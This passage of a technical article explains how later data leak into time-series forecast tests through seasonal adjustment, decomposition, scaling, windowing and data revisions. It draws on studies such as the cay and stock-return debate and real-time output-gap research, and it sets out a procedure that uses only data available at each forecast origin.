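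When a program lets the seasonal pattern change over time, later data affect its estimates however long the history is. A common choice in X-11 is a seven-year average of values for the same calendar month, with weights of 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1 fifteenths. The month's own value has a weight of 20 per cent, and the following three years have another 40 per cent. STL with a short seasonal window behaves similarly. If Christmas spending moves from December to November during the test period, the seasonal factors will follow the shift as though the forecaster had expected it.

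The eight-quarter change needs no estimated seasonal factors, because it removes any fixed yearly pattern. Hamilton found almost the same cycle in US employment with seasonally adjusted and unadjusted data.

### Splitting a series into fast and slow components

Many machine-learning forecasters go beyond trend and seasonality, splitting a series into several components, from fast to slow, and giving all of them to a neural network. *Revisiting the Efficacy of Signal Decomposition in AI-based Time Series Prediction* (Jiang, Wu and Chen, 2024) tested how much of the reported benefit of this decomposition comes from leakage.

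The study used six physical series: wave height, wind speed, humidity, solar radiation, air pressure and temperature. Each had between 9,952 and 228,526 observations, and the pressure and temperature data came from simulations. The models trained on the first 75 per cent of the data and were tested on the rest, using the previous 12 values to predict the next one. The main model was an LSTM, the recurrent network from the air-quality comparison.

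Jiang and colleagues tried three decomposition methods. Empirical mode decomposition removes one oscillation at a time, starting with the fastest, by averaging curves drawn through the peaks and troughs. A wavelet transform separates a smooth approximation from the detail. Singular spectrum analysis rebuilds the series from a few dominant patterns. For each method, they decomposed either the whole series before splitting it into training and test sets or, at each test step, only the observations before the one to be forecast.

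The table gives mean squared errors for two of the series. For comparison, the plain LSTM scored 1.543 on wind speed and 1.097 on solar radiation, and the no-change forecast scored 1.663 and 1.514.

| Components added to the LSTM | Wind, whole series | Wind, past only | Solar, whole series | Solar, past only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical mode decomposition | 0.326 | 1.979 | 0.420 | 1.206 |
| Wavelet transform | 0.131 | 1.800 | 0.103 | 1.300 |
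| Singular spectrum analysis | 0.004 | 1.825 | 0.007 | 1.385 |

With singular spectrum analysis on the whole series, the root mean squared error fell by 88 to 97 per cent across the six series, and by 91.4 per cent for wave height. (The printed squared error of the plain LSTM for wave height, 35.76, is probably a misprint, since its R-squared implies about 2.7.) When the components came from past data only, all three methods did worse than the plain LSTM on every series, with squared errors 5 to 60 per cent higher. On wind speed, they also did worse than the no-change forecast.

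Adding empirical mode decomposition to a simple feed-forward network and to a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, had the same effect. A popular variant, which trains a separate model on each component and adds up the forecasts, also leaked future data.

Most of the false gain in accuracy came from the fastest-moving components. This fits how a centred average works: when the window is short, the next value can be worked out almost directly from the average. It also suggests that a slow trend estimated over many years leaks much less future data than a fine decomposition.

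The comparison measures leakage well, but it is weaker evidence that decomposition is useless. From their description, Jiang and colleagues appear to have decomposed the whole training period at once. The components in the training data would then still contain information from later training values. The network could learn to rely on this information, which is missing in the test, as with the rule learned from the three-month average. Recomputing the components at every date in the training period as well might give better results without leakage.

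Their series are physical and mostly very long, and all the forecasts are one step ahead, so the 90 per cent figure should not be applied to a quarterly GDP series with 200 observations. But the mechanism is the same in any field, because it follows from how the methods weight past and future values.

Nikseresht (2025), in *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning*, proved this for one method, the empirical wavelet transform, which divides a series into frequency bands. The proof has three steps:

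1. Each component is a weighted average of the series, and the weights are symmetric, so the value $k$ months ahead gets the same weight as the value $k$ months back.
2. If every past value had zero weight, every future value would too. The component would then just be a constant multiple of the current value, containing all frequencies in equal proportion.
3. A component must keep some frequencies and block others, so at least one past value has a non-zero weight, and so does the matching future value.

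The proof establishes that full-sample components always contain later data, but not how much this inflates measured accuracy. Nikseresht then applied the transform to past data only, and it still lowered errors for tourist arrivals in Hong Kong in all 30 comparisons, by 3 to 11 per cent. Jiang and colleagues found the opposite. Monthly arrivals have a strong yearly pattern that a decomposition may help a network to learn. Nikseresht's results need replication because the one-month-ahead errors were only 0.3 to 0.7 per cent, against 3 to 16 per cent for published benchmarks on other test periods.

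### Scaling and filling gaps

Neural networks usually train on rescaled data. Min–max scaling subtracts the smallest value and divides by the range, so that the data run from 0 to 1. In the running example with seasonal effects, the training values run from 98 to 182. If the forecaster scales with the whole series, the maximum becomes 198, the last test value, and the scaled training data stop at 0.84. A network whose output cannot exceed 1 could then forecast up to 198, exactly as high as the series will rise, whereas with the training range it could not forecast above 182.

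For other models, scaling does not leak future data. Least squares gives the same forecasts after any rescaling of its columns, provided the regression has an intercept. A tree's splits depend only on the order of the values, so its forecasts do not change either.

Filling gaps can leak much more. Suppose a forecaster has monthly figures of 100 and 108 and draws a straight line between them to get weekly ones. The weekly values are 102, 104, 106 and 108. A model given 100 and 102 can extrapolate to 108, the figure for the end of the month. Replacing a missing March value with the average of February and April leaks the April value in the same way.

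### Windows and random splits

Forecasters often call each set of lagged values and its target a window. Cutting the series into windows before dividing them into training and test sets can put test values into the training data. If the window that predicts Tuesday is in the test set and the one that predicts Wednesday is in the training set, Tuesday's value is both a test target and a training input.

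Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, measured the effect with an LSTM on 1,462 daily temperatures from 2013 to 2017. They cut the data into windows before splitting it in the leaky version, and after splitting it in the clean version. They compared a two-way split in time order, a three-way split with a validation period, and ten-fold cross-validation, which uses each tenth of the data in turn as the test set and trains on the rest. They repeated each set-up ten times. The table shows the percentage by which leakage lowered the root mean squared error.

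| Input days, days ahead | Two-way split | Three-way split | Ten-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 1 | 0.16 | 1.93 | 3.68 |
| 7, 1 | 2.27 | 2.75 | 7.17 |
| 3, 1 | 0.15 | 4.60 | 4.81 |
| 10, 2 | −2.46 | 1.64 | 19.29 |
| 10, 3 | 2.56 | 4.97 | 20.51 |

The two-way split hardly leaks because the windows that straddle its single boundary take their targets from the test period and their inputs from the training period, and a real forecaster would have those inputs too. In ten-fold cross-validation, most test blocks have training windows on both sides, and the windows just after a block contain values from it.

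The largest figures are uncertain. The 19.29 per cent depends on a clean error that varied widely between runs, with a mean of 2.09 and a standard deviation of 0.47. Albelali and Ahmed conclude that shorter input windows increase leakage, but their ten-fold results for ten, seven and three days (3.68, 7.17 and 4.81) do not rise consistently as the window shortens. Their clean ten-fold version also trains on dates after the test block, so the comparison measures only the part of the leakage that comes from overlapping windows.

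A random split spreads test dates throughout the series, so nearly all of them have neighbours in the training data. This matters most when the features include time. Suppose a series follows $100 + 2t$, and a tree's only feature is the quarter number $t$. If the tree is trained on quarters 1 to 40, it must extrapolate. It forecasts 180 for every later quarter and has a mean absolute error of 9.0 over the next eight quarters. If the test set is instead eight isolated quarters scattered through the series, the tree can interpolate, and its forecast is a neighbouring quarter's value, which is off by only 2.

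The effect can also be negligible. The Stanford course chapter *Backtesting and Time Series Validation* predicts daily air quality in Los Angeles with a linear regression on recent values and the day of the year. A random split gave an R-squared of 0.664 and an average error of 15.4. Training on 2021 and 2022 and testing on 2023 gave 0.686 and 16.4, so the random split looks worse by R-squared but better by average error. A regression with five coefficients cannot memorise neighbouring days, and the day of the year does not identify the year. The two test sets also cover different dates, so part of the difference may not come from leakage.

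### When little leaks

A formula like the one for the December effect applies to a straight trend line. If the series varies around a stable line, including the last quarter in the fit shrinks that quarter's error by about $4/n$, where $n$ is the number of quarters, or 8 per cent with 48 quarters and 2 per cent with 200. Leakage is therefore small when the trend and seasonal pattern are stable, the sample is long, and the method estimates only a few numbers from it.

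The forecaster cannot check the stability condition in advance, because it concerns the test period. In the series that stopped growing, nothing in the training data indicated that the full-sample line would cut the error nearly in half. Measuring how much a particular shortcut leaks requires running the leak-free version as well, so a forecaster who checks saves no work by using the shortcut.

Even a small leak can hide a real improvement in a close comparison or create a false one. A leak that lowers the forecast error by 2 per cent lowers the squared error by about 4 per cent, a larger reduction than Kejriwal and Yu's better trend estimates achieved on any of their eight headline US series.

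## Economic cases in which later data flattered a forecast

Statistical agencies revise economic figures for years after first publishing them, whereas a temperature record normally stays as the instrument recorded it. A test on economic data can therefore use future information in two ways. In estimation with later data, the test fits a trend, a regression weight or a seasonal factor to observations from after the forecast origin. In later revision, it uses observations from before the origin, but with values that the agency published only afterwards. In August 2025, for example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of US job growth in May and June by a combined 258,000, according to Saad and Walker. A test of a July 2025 payroll forecast that takes the lowered figures as inputs uses numbers that no forecaster had in July.

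Researchers can separate the two effects by running the same forecast in three versions.

| Version | Values of the data | Observations used for estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Full-sample | Latest vintage | All, including the test period |
| Recursive | Latest vintage | Up to each forecast origin |
| Real-time | Vintage available at each forecast origin | Up to each forecast origin |

The difference in accuracy between the full-sample and recursive versions measures the effect of estimating with later data, and the difference between the recursive and real-time versions measures the effect of data revisions.

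### The consumption–wealth ratio and stock returns

In 2001 Martin Lettau and Sydney Ludvigson published evidence that household spending in the United States helps to predict stock returns. CFA Institute's *Consumption, Aggregate Wealth, and Expected Stock Returns* (2002), a summary of their paper, explains the reasoning. Households prefer smooth consumption, so if they expect low returns they cut spending early, and it falls below its usual relationship with their wealth and income. If they expect high returns, they spend more. The deviation from the usual relationship should therefore predict returns:

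$$cay_t = c_t - \beta_a a_t - \beta_y y_t$$

Here $c_t$ is the logarithm of consumption per head, $a_t$ of household net worth and $y_t$ of after-tax labour income, all in real terms. Nobody observes the weights $\beta_a$ and $\beta_y$, so Lettau and Ludvigson estimated them by regression on quarterly data from 1952 to 1998:

$$c_t = \alpha + \beta_a a_t + \beta_y y_t + \sum_{i=-k}^{k}\left(b_{a,i}\,\Delta a_{t-i} + b_{y,i}\,\Delta y_{t-i}\right) + \varepsilon_t$$

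The sums contain past and future changes in wealth and income. They correct the weights for feedback between the three series but are not used to compute $cay_t$ itself. The estimated weights were about 0.3 on wealth and 0.6 on income. The value of cay for 1970 thus depended on data up to 1998, but only through these two weights.

The relationship between cay and returns looked strong. In *Consumer Expectations and Short Horizon Return Predictability*, Kalotay, Gray and Sin (2005) extended the sample to early 2003 and regressed quarterly S&P 500 returns on the previous quarter's cay. The coefficient was 2.05, so when cay was 0.01 higher, the next quarter's return was about 2 percentage points higher on average. R-squared was 9.4 per cent, compared with 1.9 per cent for the dividend yield, a more traditional predictor. The long rise in share prices does not inflate the R-squared for cay, because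 the regression predicts returns rather than price levels.

Lettau and Ludvigson also tested cay out of sample, re-estimating the weights each quarter from 1968. Their forecasts had lower squared errors than a forecast based on the previous quarter's return. The improvement was larger when they fixed the weights at their full-sample values, and they attributed this difference to sampling error in the early estimates.

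Brennan and Xia (2005), in *tay's as good as cay*, ran a similar regression with calendar time in place of log consumption. The residual, which they called tay, forecast returns at least as well as cay, even though calendar time contains no information about expectations. When they re-estimated both measures each period using only the data available by then, both lost their out-of-sample forecasting power. They concluded that cay's predictive power came mainly from look-ahead bias, the use of later data in estimation.

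Calendar time can replace consumption because consumption per head grows steadily, so its logarithm stays fairly close to a straight line. Wealth swings much more, mainly because of share prices. The residuals of a regression with a constant average zero over the sample, so quarters when wealth is far above the fitted line must balance quarters when it is below. When the low quarters come later, wealth has to fall relative to the line in between, usually because stock returns are poor. The residual can therefore seem to predict returns even if share prices follow a random walk. Nelson and Kang found a similar spurious cycle in detrended random walks.

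### The case for full-sample estimation

Lettau and Ludvigson first replied to Brennan and Xia in 2002, when the criticism was still a working paper. Their published reply, *tay's as good as cay: Reply* (2005), appeared directly after Brennan and Xia's article in the same journal. Kalotay and colleagues summarise the 2002 reply.

One argument is that economists should estimate the weights as precisely as possible because, in theory, they reflect shares of total wealth, which the households in the model know. In *On the Real-Time Forecasting Ability of the Consumption-Wealth Ratio*, Guo (2003) reports a related point from Lettau and Ludvigson, that the right data depend on the question. Someone asking whether expected returns vary over time should use the full sample and the latest vintage, but an investor or a central bank must act on the data it has and should worry about revisions.

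Another argument rests on cointegration, which means that several series each wander without limit while some weighted combination of them does not. If consumption, wealth and income are cointegrated, any deviation from their long-run relationship must eventually close, so it must predict a change in at least one of them. Lettau and Ludvigson found that cay did not forecast consumption, labour income or wealth outside the stock market, so by elimination it should forecast the stock market. Cointegration also makes the weights easier to estimate, because the typical error shrinks in proportion to the length of the sample instead of its square root. Four times as much data therefore cuts the error by three quarters instead of half.

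These arguments give good reason to study cay with the full sample, but an investor in 1970 could not have known the full-sample weights. The second argument also assumes cointegration, which is hard to verify because full-sample residuals tend to return to zero even when the series have no lasting relationship. The theory alone also does not explain why a time trend should do as well as consumption. Guo offers a partial answer, finding that tay loses its predictive power alongside cay once the regression also includes past stock market variance and a short-term interest rate measured against its recent average.

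Lee and Hahn (2006), in *Interpreting the predictive power of the consumption–wealth ratio*, traced the problem to a missing time trend. Suppose the true relationship is

$$c_t = \kappa + \delta t + \beta_a a_t + \beta_y y_t + u_t$$

and the economist leaves out $\delta t$. Wealth and income then stand in for the trend, and the regression gives them the wrong weights, $b_a$ and $b_y$. Apart from a constant, the estimated cay is

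$$u_t + \left[\delta t - (b_a-\beta_a)\,a_t - (b_y-\beta_y)\,y_t\right]$$

$u_t$ is the deviation that the theory describes, and the term in brackets is a slow-moving bias. Lee and Hahn found that most of cay's predictive power came from the bias. The bracketed term is calendar time minus multiples of wealth and income, the same form as tay, which may explain why tay worked so well. A biased measure can still forecast, but household expectations no longer explain why.

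Rudd and Whelan questioned the data series themselves. When they used measures of consumption, assets and income that they considered consistent with the theory, deviations from the estimated common trend did not predict excess stock returns out of sample.

Kalotay and colleagues treated the weights as uncertain instead of fixed and known. They still found evidence of predictability, which goes against the strongest version of Brennan and Xia's criticism. But the uncertainty was large enough that cay did not necessarily give useful signals to a risk-averse investor who had no outside knowledge of the weights.

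### cay in the data investors had

Brennan and Xia's out-of-sample test didn't use later data to estimate the weights, but it did use figures that had since been revised. Guo (2008), in *Data Revisions and Out-of-Sample Stock Return Predictability*, collected consumption and income figures as they stood at the end of each quarter from 1968 to 2002. For each quarter, Guo estimated the weights from data up to that point and forecast the next quarter's return, using either the figures available then or the 2002 vintage. The table gives root mean squared errors, where 0.09 means about 9 percentage points. The extra predictors are past stock market variance and the relative interest rate.

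| Forecast | 1968–2002 | 1996–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant return | 0.0907 | 0.1042 |
| cay, revised data | 0.0916 | 0.1063 |
| cay, real-time data | 0.0957 | 0.1145 |
| cay and extra predictors, revised data | 0.0895 | 0.1014 |
| cay and extra predictors, real-time data | 0.0938 | 0.1123 |

Over the whole period, the model with extra predictors beat the constant return by 1.3 per cent on revised data but was 3.4 per cent worse on real-time data. Real-time figures for net worth exist only from 1995, so the 1968–2002 column uses the 2002 figures for net worth throughout. This should matter little, because net worth moves mainly with share prices, which are not revised. From 1996, the first and latest estimates of net worth growth had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.50 for labour income.

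Guo also simulated an investor who held shares when the model with extra predictors forecast a positive return above the risk-free rate, and bonds otherwise. An investment of $100 in 1968 grew to $7,621 by the end of 2002 with revised data, about 13.4 per cent a year, but to only $2,567 with real-time data, or 9.9 per cent a year. The real-time result was hardly more than the $2,483 from holding shares throughout. Part of the shortfall came from the price indices that the Bureau of Economic Analysis used before 1996. Deflating all three series by the price of consumption raised the real-time result to $3,542, less than half the figure from revised data.

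One accounting change explains much of the difference in 1996 and 1997. In 1999 the Bureau reclassified employer contributions to government employees' pension plans, along with the dividends and interest paid to those plans. This lowered labour income as cay measures it, which raised cay for earlier years. In the data available in 1996 and 1997, cay was well below its average, which was a signal to sell shares, but in the 2002 vintage it was at or above its average for those years. An investor who followed the original signal would have missed a large rise in share prices.

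Guo concludes that revisions, rather than look-ahead bias, explain most of the poor real-time performance, which is true of the model with extra predictors. But with cay alone, recursive estimation on revised data already did worse than a constant return, as Brennan and Xia had found, and switching to real-time data raised the error by a further 4.5 per cent. Hindsight may also have influenced the choice of extra predictors, since Guo's earlier work had shown that adding past variance restored cay's forecasting power on much the same history of returns. Guo accepts that data mining cannot be ruled out until more data arrive.

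Guo still thinks the results support the theory, because a sound measure should forecast best when its inputs contain the fewest errors. An investor could also have reclassified the pension contributions without waiting for the Bureau, but would have had to choose the right accounting change out of many, three years before the Bureau made it.

Lettau and Ludvigson later revised cay with Bianchi in *Monetary Policy and Asset Valuation* (2016). They found occasional shifts in its average level and noted that conventional estimates, which assume a constant average, became more persistent as the sample grew. Allowing for shifts may describe history better, but a forecaster has to recognise a shift soon after it happens. In *Reconciling the Return Predictability Evidence*, Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh adjusted other financial ratios for shifts. The adjusted ratios had a stable relationship with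 returns in sample, but it was hard to exploit in real time, mainly because the size of a shift was uncertain.

### The output gap and inflation

Economists also detrend output to forecast inflation. The output gap is the percentage difference between GDP and potential output, the level that the economy can produce with normal use of labour and equipment. In many models, a positive gap pushes inflation up. Nobody observes potential output, so economists estimate it, often as a trend in GDP. Forecasters need the latest value of that trend, but later data change that value the most.

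The running example without seasonal effects, which grows by 2 a quarter until quarter 40 and then stops growing, shows how large the changes can be. The table compares gaps from a line fitted to the data available in each quarter with gaps from a line fitted to all 48 quarters, both in the units of the series, not percentages.

| Quarter | Gap estimated at the time | Gap estimated in quarter 48 |
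|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0 | +3.4 |
| 40 | 0 | +4.1 |
| 44 | −6.3 | −3.3 |
| 48 | −10.6 | −10.6 |

The estimated gap for quarter 40 rose from zero to 4.1, or 2.3 per cent of the trend, even though the existing data were not revised. Looking back from quarter 48, an economist sees an economy that overheated before it stalled. If inflation rose around quarter 40, the later estimate of the gap would appear to have predicted it, although the estimate at the time was zero.

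Athanasios Orphanides and Simon van Norden measured this problem in US data in *The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time* (2002). They applied several standard detrending methods to successive vintages of GDP and separated the effect of data revisions from that of later observations, much as Guo did for cay. Revisions to the estimated gap were persistent and about as large as the gap itself. Most of the change came from unreliable estimates of the trend at the end of the sample, though revised GDP figures also mattered. Methods that also used inflation to estimate the gap were no more reliable.

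In *The Reliability of Inflation Forecasts Based on Output Gap Estimates in Real Time* (2005), Orphanides and van Norden found that many output gaps estimated with hindsight seemed useful for predicting inflation, but real-time estimates from the same methods did much worse. The real-time gaps looked even weaker when compared with a simple forecast from past inflation and output growth, which does not require a trend estimate. Forecast performance also varied between periods of high and low inflation, so a good record in one period was a poor guide to the next.

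They found that later observations did most of the damage to the output gap, whereas Guo found that revisions did most of the damage to the fuller cay model. The results differ partly because later data change two weights in cay that are estimated from decades of data, but change the output gap's trend at every recent date.

Newer methods can reduce the problem. Kamber, Morley and Wong (2018) estimated the output gap from forecasts of output growth, limiting how much of each shock could be treated as a change in trend. Their real-time gaps were revised less and predicted inflation better than those from the Hodrick–Prescott filter and several other common methods. This is evidence that the choice of filter matters, though it is easier to beat other gap estimates than a forecast that doesn't use a gap.

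*Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap* (Barigozzi, Lissona and Luciani, 2025) estimates the output gap from 118 quarterly series covering 2001 to 2024. The paper keeps most of the series in levels, because differencing would discard information about the common trend. The model explains the series with a few common factors, which it splits into one shared trend and a cycle. Potential output is the part of GDP that follows the shared trend and GDP's own slowly changing trend, and the output gap is the part that follows the cycle. Barigozzi and colleagues report that their gap estimate gives better inflation forecasts than common methods do.

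That result matters to a real-time forecaster only if each forecast uses a gap estimated without later data, but parts of the method depend on hindsight. The model estimates its factors with a smoother that uses observations from after each date. It also has a separate component for the pandemic, which it dates from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2021, and nobody in 2020 knew when that period would end. A forecaster could re-estimate the factors at each forecast origin, but would have had to handle the pandemic differently while it was under way.

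Estimates of the output gap can still disagree years later. Barigozzi and colleagues' estimate was in line with those of the European Commission and the International Monetary Fund until the recession of 2011–2012, but from then on it implied less spare capacity than theirs did. The result of an evaluation that treats one later estimate as the true gap therefore depends on which estimate it uses.

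### Seasonal factors after April 2020

Seasonal factors can take a long time to settle, as the pandemic showed. Saad and Walker ran X-13 repeatedly on eight monthly US series, adding one month at a time and re-estimating everything, including the model and the list of outliers. They tracked the seasonal factor for the first month of the shock, which was April 2020 for seven series and May 2020 for business inventories. They used one vintage of unadjusted data, through September 2025, so every change in a factor came from re-estimating it with later data.

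The largest revision to the April 2020 seasonal factor came 37 months later, in May 2023, for payroll employment and housing starts, and 33 months later, in January 2023, for retail sales. For every series except durable-goods orders, the largest revision came at least ten months after the shock. Most of these revisions exceeded the 95th percentile of pre-pandemic revisions, although the one for housing starts only roughly reached it.

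X-13 revises slowly because it estimates April's seasonal factor from neighbouring Aprils, and the next three came in 2021, 2022 and 2023. It also treated much of the first shock as an outlier. For payrolls, industrial production and retail sales, it estimated outlier effects of about 15 to 20 per cent, and the seasonal factor for the shock month was within about 0.1 per cent of the previous year's. A forecaster in spring 2020 would therefore have seen almost no change in the seasonal pattern.

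Seasonal adjustment can also mislead just before a shock, as it did in housing. Saad and Walker cite Bryson and Cornwall (2026), who found that the housing collapse coincided with the usual winter low in construction. Standard adjustment overstated housing starts just before the collapse, and so exaggerated the fall that followed.

Saad and Walker's own method gives a probability distribution for the seasonal component instead of a single estimate. It forecast six of the eight unadjusted series better than X-13, though mostly by margins within the range of chance. They also scored both methods' 95 per cent forecast ranges, favouring narrow ranges and penalising outcomes outside them. Their method did better on seven series, with scores 33 per cent lower for core consumer prices and 24 per cent lower for retail sales. Its point forecasts for retail sales were no better than X-13's, so the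 gain on that series came entirely from the ranges. Each forecast used only observations up to its origin, but the values appear to come from the 2025 vintage, which would make the test recursive rather than real-time.

The two methods ended with similar seasonal patterns, with a median correlation of 0.97, but reached them at different speeds. The probabilistic method made its largest adjustment two to five months after the shock for every series. X-13 made its largest monthly adjustment 10 to 12 months after the shock for five of the series.

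The probabilistic method also estimates how far a factor is likely to change. In the shock month, this estimate was above its historical 95th percentile for four of the eight series. Three months later it was above it for all eight, with a median of 8.1 times its usual level. The shock-month estimates were still too low, and only two of the eight actual revisions over the next six months fell inside their 90 per cent ranges. Seven fell inside the ranges estimated three months later. Over the first seven monthly origins, the ranges contained 40 of 56 revisions, or 71 per cent.

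An automatic run of X-13 can differ from what an agency publishes because statisticians can override it, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics did when it switched household series to additive factors in 2020. Saad and Walker compared the two by applying X-13 to the unadjusted data available at each release. They closely reproduced the official revisions for five series, including payrolls and retail sales, but not for housing starts or the two consumer-price series.

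Someone who trains a model on today's adjusted data therefore uses seasonal factors that a forecaster in 2020 did not have. Saad and Walker did not measure how much this changes forecast accuracy, but a simple example suggests the size of the effect. Suppose a series falls 10 per cent below its trend in April 2020, and the program estimates each April factor with X-11's seven-year average, which gives the year being estimated a 20 per cent weight. If the program does not treat the fall as an outlier, the fall lowers the factor for April 2020 by about 2 per cent. The adjusted fall is then about 8 per cent, so a forecast that missed it completely has an error of about 8 per cent instead of 10.

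The average also carries the shock back into earlier years. The factors for April 2019, 2018 and 2017 fall by about 2, 1.3 and 0.7 per cent, so the adjusted figures for those months rise by similar amounts. If a model were trained on today's version of the data up to 2019, its training data would show April growing stronger each year, a pattern that was not in the figures published in 2019. Treating the fall as an outlier greatly reduces the effect. But if the program left even a tenth of the fall untreated, the adjusted figure for April 2019 would be 0.2 per cent too high. On payrolls of 150 million, that is 300,000 jobs, more than a typical month's growth at the time.

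In this example, the false pattern would make a forecast for April 2020 worse, because it points up while the series falls. A gradual change, such as Christmas shopping moving into November, makes the forecast better, because later data shift the seasonal factors in the training data in the direction the season is already moving.

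## A procedure that uses only data available at the time

A forecaster can keep later data out of a test by redoing the preprocessing at every forecast origin, using only the figures that existed at that point. The test then measures errors from both the preprocessing and the model.

### The steps

Before starting, the forecaster fixes the horizon, the list of forecast origins, and the version of the data that will count as the actual value. At each origin, the program then does the following:

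1. Load the vintage available on the origin date. Its last observation may be a month or a quarter older than the origin.
2. Estimate the trend and seasonal factors from this vintage alone, and extend both to the target date.
3. Subtract them from the data, and calculate any scaling from the remainder.
4. Build the training examples by repeating steps 1 to 3 for each earlier origin. Keep only examples whose target was published by the current origin.
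5. Fit the model and forecast the remainder for the target date.
6. Undo the scaling, then add back the extended trend and seasonal factor.
7. Save the forecast with its origin and vintage date.
8. When the actual value comes out, score the forecast in original units alongside the simple benchmarks.
9. Move the origin forward one period and return to step 1.

With differencing, step 2 has nothing to estimate, and step 6 adds the forecast changes to the last published level.

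For US data, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps past vintages in an archive called ALFRED. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (Ahmed, 2026) sets out a procedure for using it, which requires both values in any change to come from the same vintage. Suppose the vintage for quarter 40 gives 182 for that quarter, and the next vintage revises it to 180 and gives 184 for quarter 41. Published growth is 184 − 180 = 4, but subtracting the old 182 from the new 184 gives 2, a figure that no agency published.

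The forecaster must choose in advance which version of the actual value to measure errors against, because the choice can change the result. On simulated data, Ahmed gave a linear model later revisions of its past inputs. Its average error against the first published values rose from 0.979 to 1.173. Against the values in force 180 days later, its error fell from 0.748 to 0.671, a difference that could be due to chance. The test had only 48 forecasts for each version, and Ahmed has not yet run the procedure on real vintages.

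### One origin of the example series

In the seasonal example series, with the origin at quarter 40 and no revisions, the regression on time and quarter indicators is fitted to quarters 1 to 40. It again gives a slope of 2 and a first-quarter effect of +4. The trend extended to quarter 41 is 182. The remainder is zero in all 40 quarters, so there is nothing to scale and the model forecasts a remainder of zero. The forecast for quarter 41 is 182 + 4 + 0 = 186.

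Suppose the actual value is 178. The error is 8, or 1.32 times the MASE denominator of 6.05. The origin then moves to quarter 41, and the program reruns the regression on 41 quarters, which lowers the slope to 1.97. If the model still forecasts a remainder of zero, the forecast for quarter 42 is 177.4 instead of 178, and the forecast for quarter 45 is 192.6 instead of 194.

If the program had included quarter 41 in the regression before forecasting it, the error would have been 6.7 instead of 8, because the low value would have pulled down the estimated trend and first-quarter effect.

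### Re-estimating or holding the estimates fixed

A forecaster can also estimate the trend and seasonal factors once, at the first test origin, and keep them for the whole test. This doesn't leak future data either, but the estimates go out of date. One-quarter-ahead forecasts from the trend line alone show how large the resulting error is for the series that grows by 2 a quarter until quarter 40.

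| Trend line | Mean absolute error, quarters 41–48 |
|---|---|
| Fitted once to quarters 1–40 | 9.0 |
| Fitted again at every origin | 7.2 |
| Fitted to all 48 quarters (leaks) | 4.8 |

Refitting helps only a little because each new quarter joins at least 40 old ones. A line fitted to a shorter recent window would adapt faster, but its slope would be noisier. The forecaster should choose the window length as part of the method, before the test.

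Refitting a line takes almost no computation, but retraining a large model at every forecast origin can be expensive. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten machine-learning models on 28,298 daily series of Walmart sales, each covering one product in one store, and on weekly sales of 15,053 products from online sellers. Retraining less often kept accuracy about the same and cut computing costs. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) reports a possible saving of up to 75 per cent.

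The type of model may also not need to be reselected every period. *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?* (Katz, 2026) compared ways of updating exponential smoothing models on 47,982 monthly M4 series. Reselecting the type on a less frequent fixed schedule was about as accurate as reselecting it every period. Reselecting only when recent errors suggested a better type improved on the fixed schedule by 0.4 per cent at 18 months.

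A reasonable compromise is therefore to re-estimate the trend and seasonal factors at every origin and retrain the model less often. Neither Zanotti nor Katz tested that combination, and Zanotti's models were trained on thousands of series. A model trained on one short economic series gains more from each new observation and takes little compute to retrain.

### Making training resemble use

Forecasters are most tempted to shorten step 4, because it is much easier to run the smoother once on the whole training period and use its output as training features. This doesn't inflate the test score, since the training features use no test data, but the model trains on smooth mid-sample estimates and then receives noisy end-of-sample estimates when it forecasts.

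Suppose a series without seasonality grows by 2 a quarter to reach 140 in quarter 20, then stays at 140 until quarter 40. A line fitted to all 40 quarters puts quarter 20 about 10 above trend, but a line fitted only to the first 20 quarters puts it exactly on trend. After quarter 20, the remainder from the 40-quarter line falls by about 1 every quarter. A model trained on that remainder can learn that a gap of 10 is followed by a decline, but a forecaster in quarter 20 could not have used this signal because they would have measured no gap.

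Repeating steps 1 to 3 for each earlier origin avoids this. The features for quarter 20 come from a line fitted to quarters 1 to 20, and the target is the gap between quarter 21 and that line extended by one quarter. *VMDNet* (2025), a method for forecasting electricity demand, likewise decomposes each input window separately, using only the observations in that window.

Repeating the decomposition at each forecast origin can change what a component represents. Nikseresht found the boundaries between frequency bands on the training sample and kept them fixed, but recomputed the components at each test origin. A network input that represented the yearly cycle in training therefore still represented it in the test.

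This approach leaves fewer training examples. With four lags, 40 quarters of data yield 36 one-quarter-ahead examples, but only 20 if the forecaster wants at least 20 quarters of data for every trend estimate. The early trend estimates are also noisier than the one at quarter 40, so the training examples only approximately match the inputs the model receives when it forecasts.

The computing time depends on whether the code saves its results. With the first trend estimates at quarter 20 and test origins from quarter 40 to 47, the code computes 28 sets of estimates if it saves each one, but 196 if it recomputes all the earlier ones at every test origin. For 123 monthly series with 20 years of test origins, running a seasonal adjustment program at each origin takes 29,520 runs, or about eight hours at one second each. Rebuilding 20 years of training features doubles that time. The runs are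 independent, so several processors can share them.

First differencing, seasonal differencing and subtracting the mean of the input window use only past values and require no estimates from the full sample. If the data are never revised, these transformations can be computed once for the whole series, which gives exactly the same features as recomputing them at every forecast origin.

### Longer horizons

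When a model forecasts more than one period ahead, it can't yet use the most recent training examples because their target values haven't been observed. *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (2026) gives the rule that, with horizon $H$ and origin $n$, a training example from date $s$ is usable only if $s + H \le n$. A model that forecasts eight quarters ahead from quarter 40 can therefore train only on examples dated up to quarter 32, which leaves 29 examples if it uses four lags. Including the example from quarter 36 would require the value for quarter 44.

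Seasonal lags cause a similar mistake inside the forecast. A seasonal naive forecast made at quarter 40 cannot use quarter 41 to predict quarter 45, because that value does not exist yet. It must repeat the value for quarter 37. A program that always looks four quarters back from the target would use test values for half of an eight-quarter forecast. *When Does Retrieval Help Time-Series Forecasting?* (2026) describes this error in hourly data. With a 24-hour lag and a 336-hour horizon, 93 per cent of the outputs were copies of future values. On one dataset, the faulty version appeared to lower a model's squared error by 15 per cent, while the correct one raised it by 6 per cent.

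### Choosing the transformation before the test

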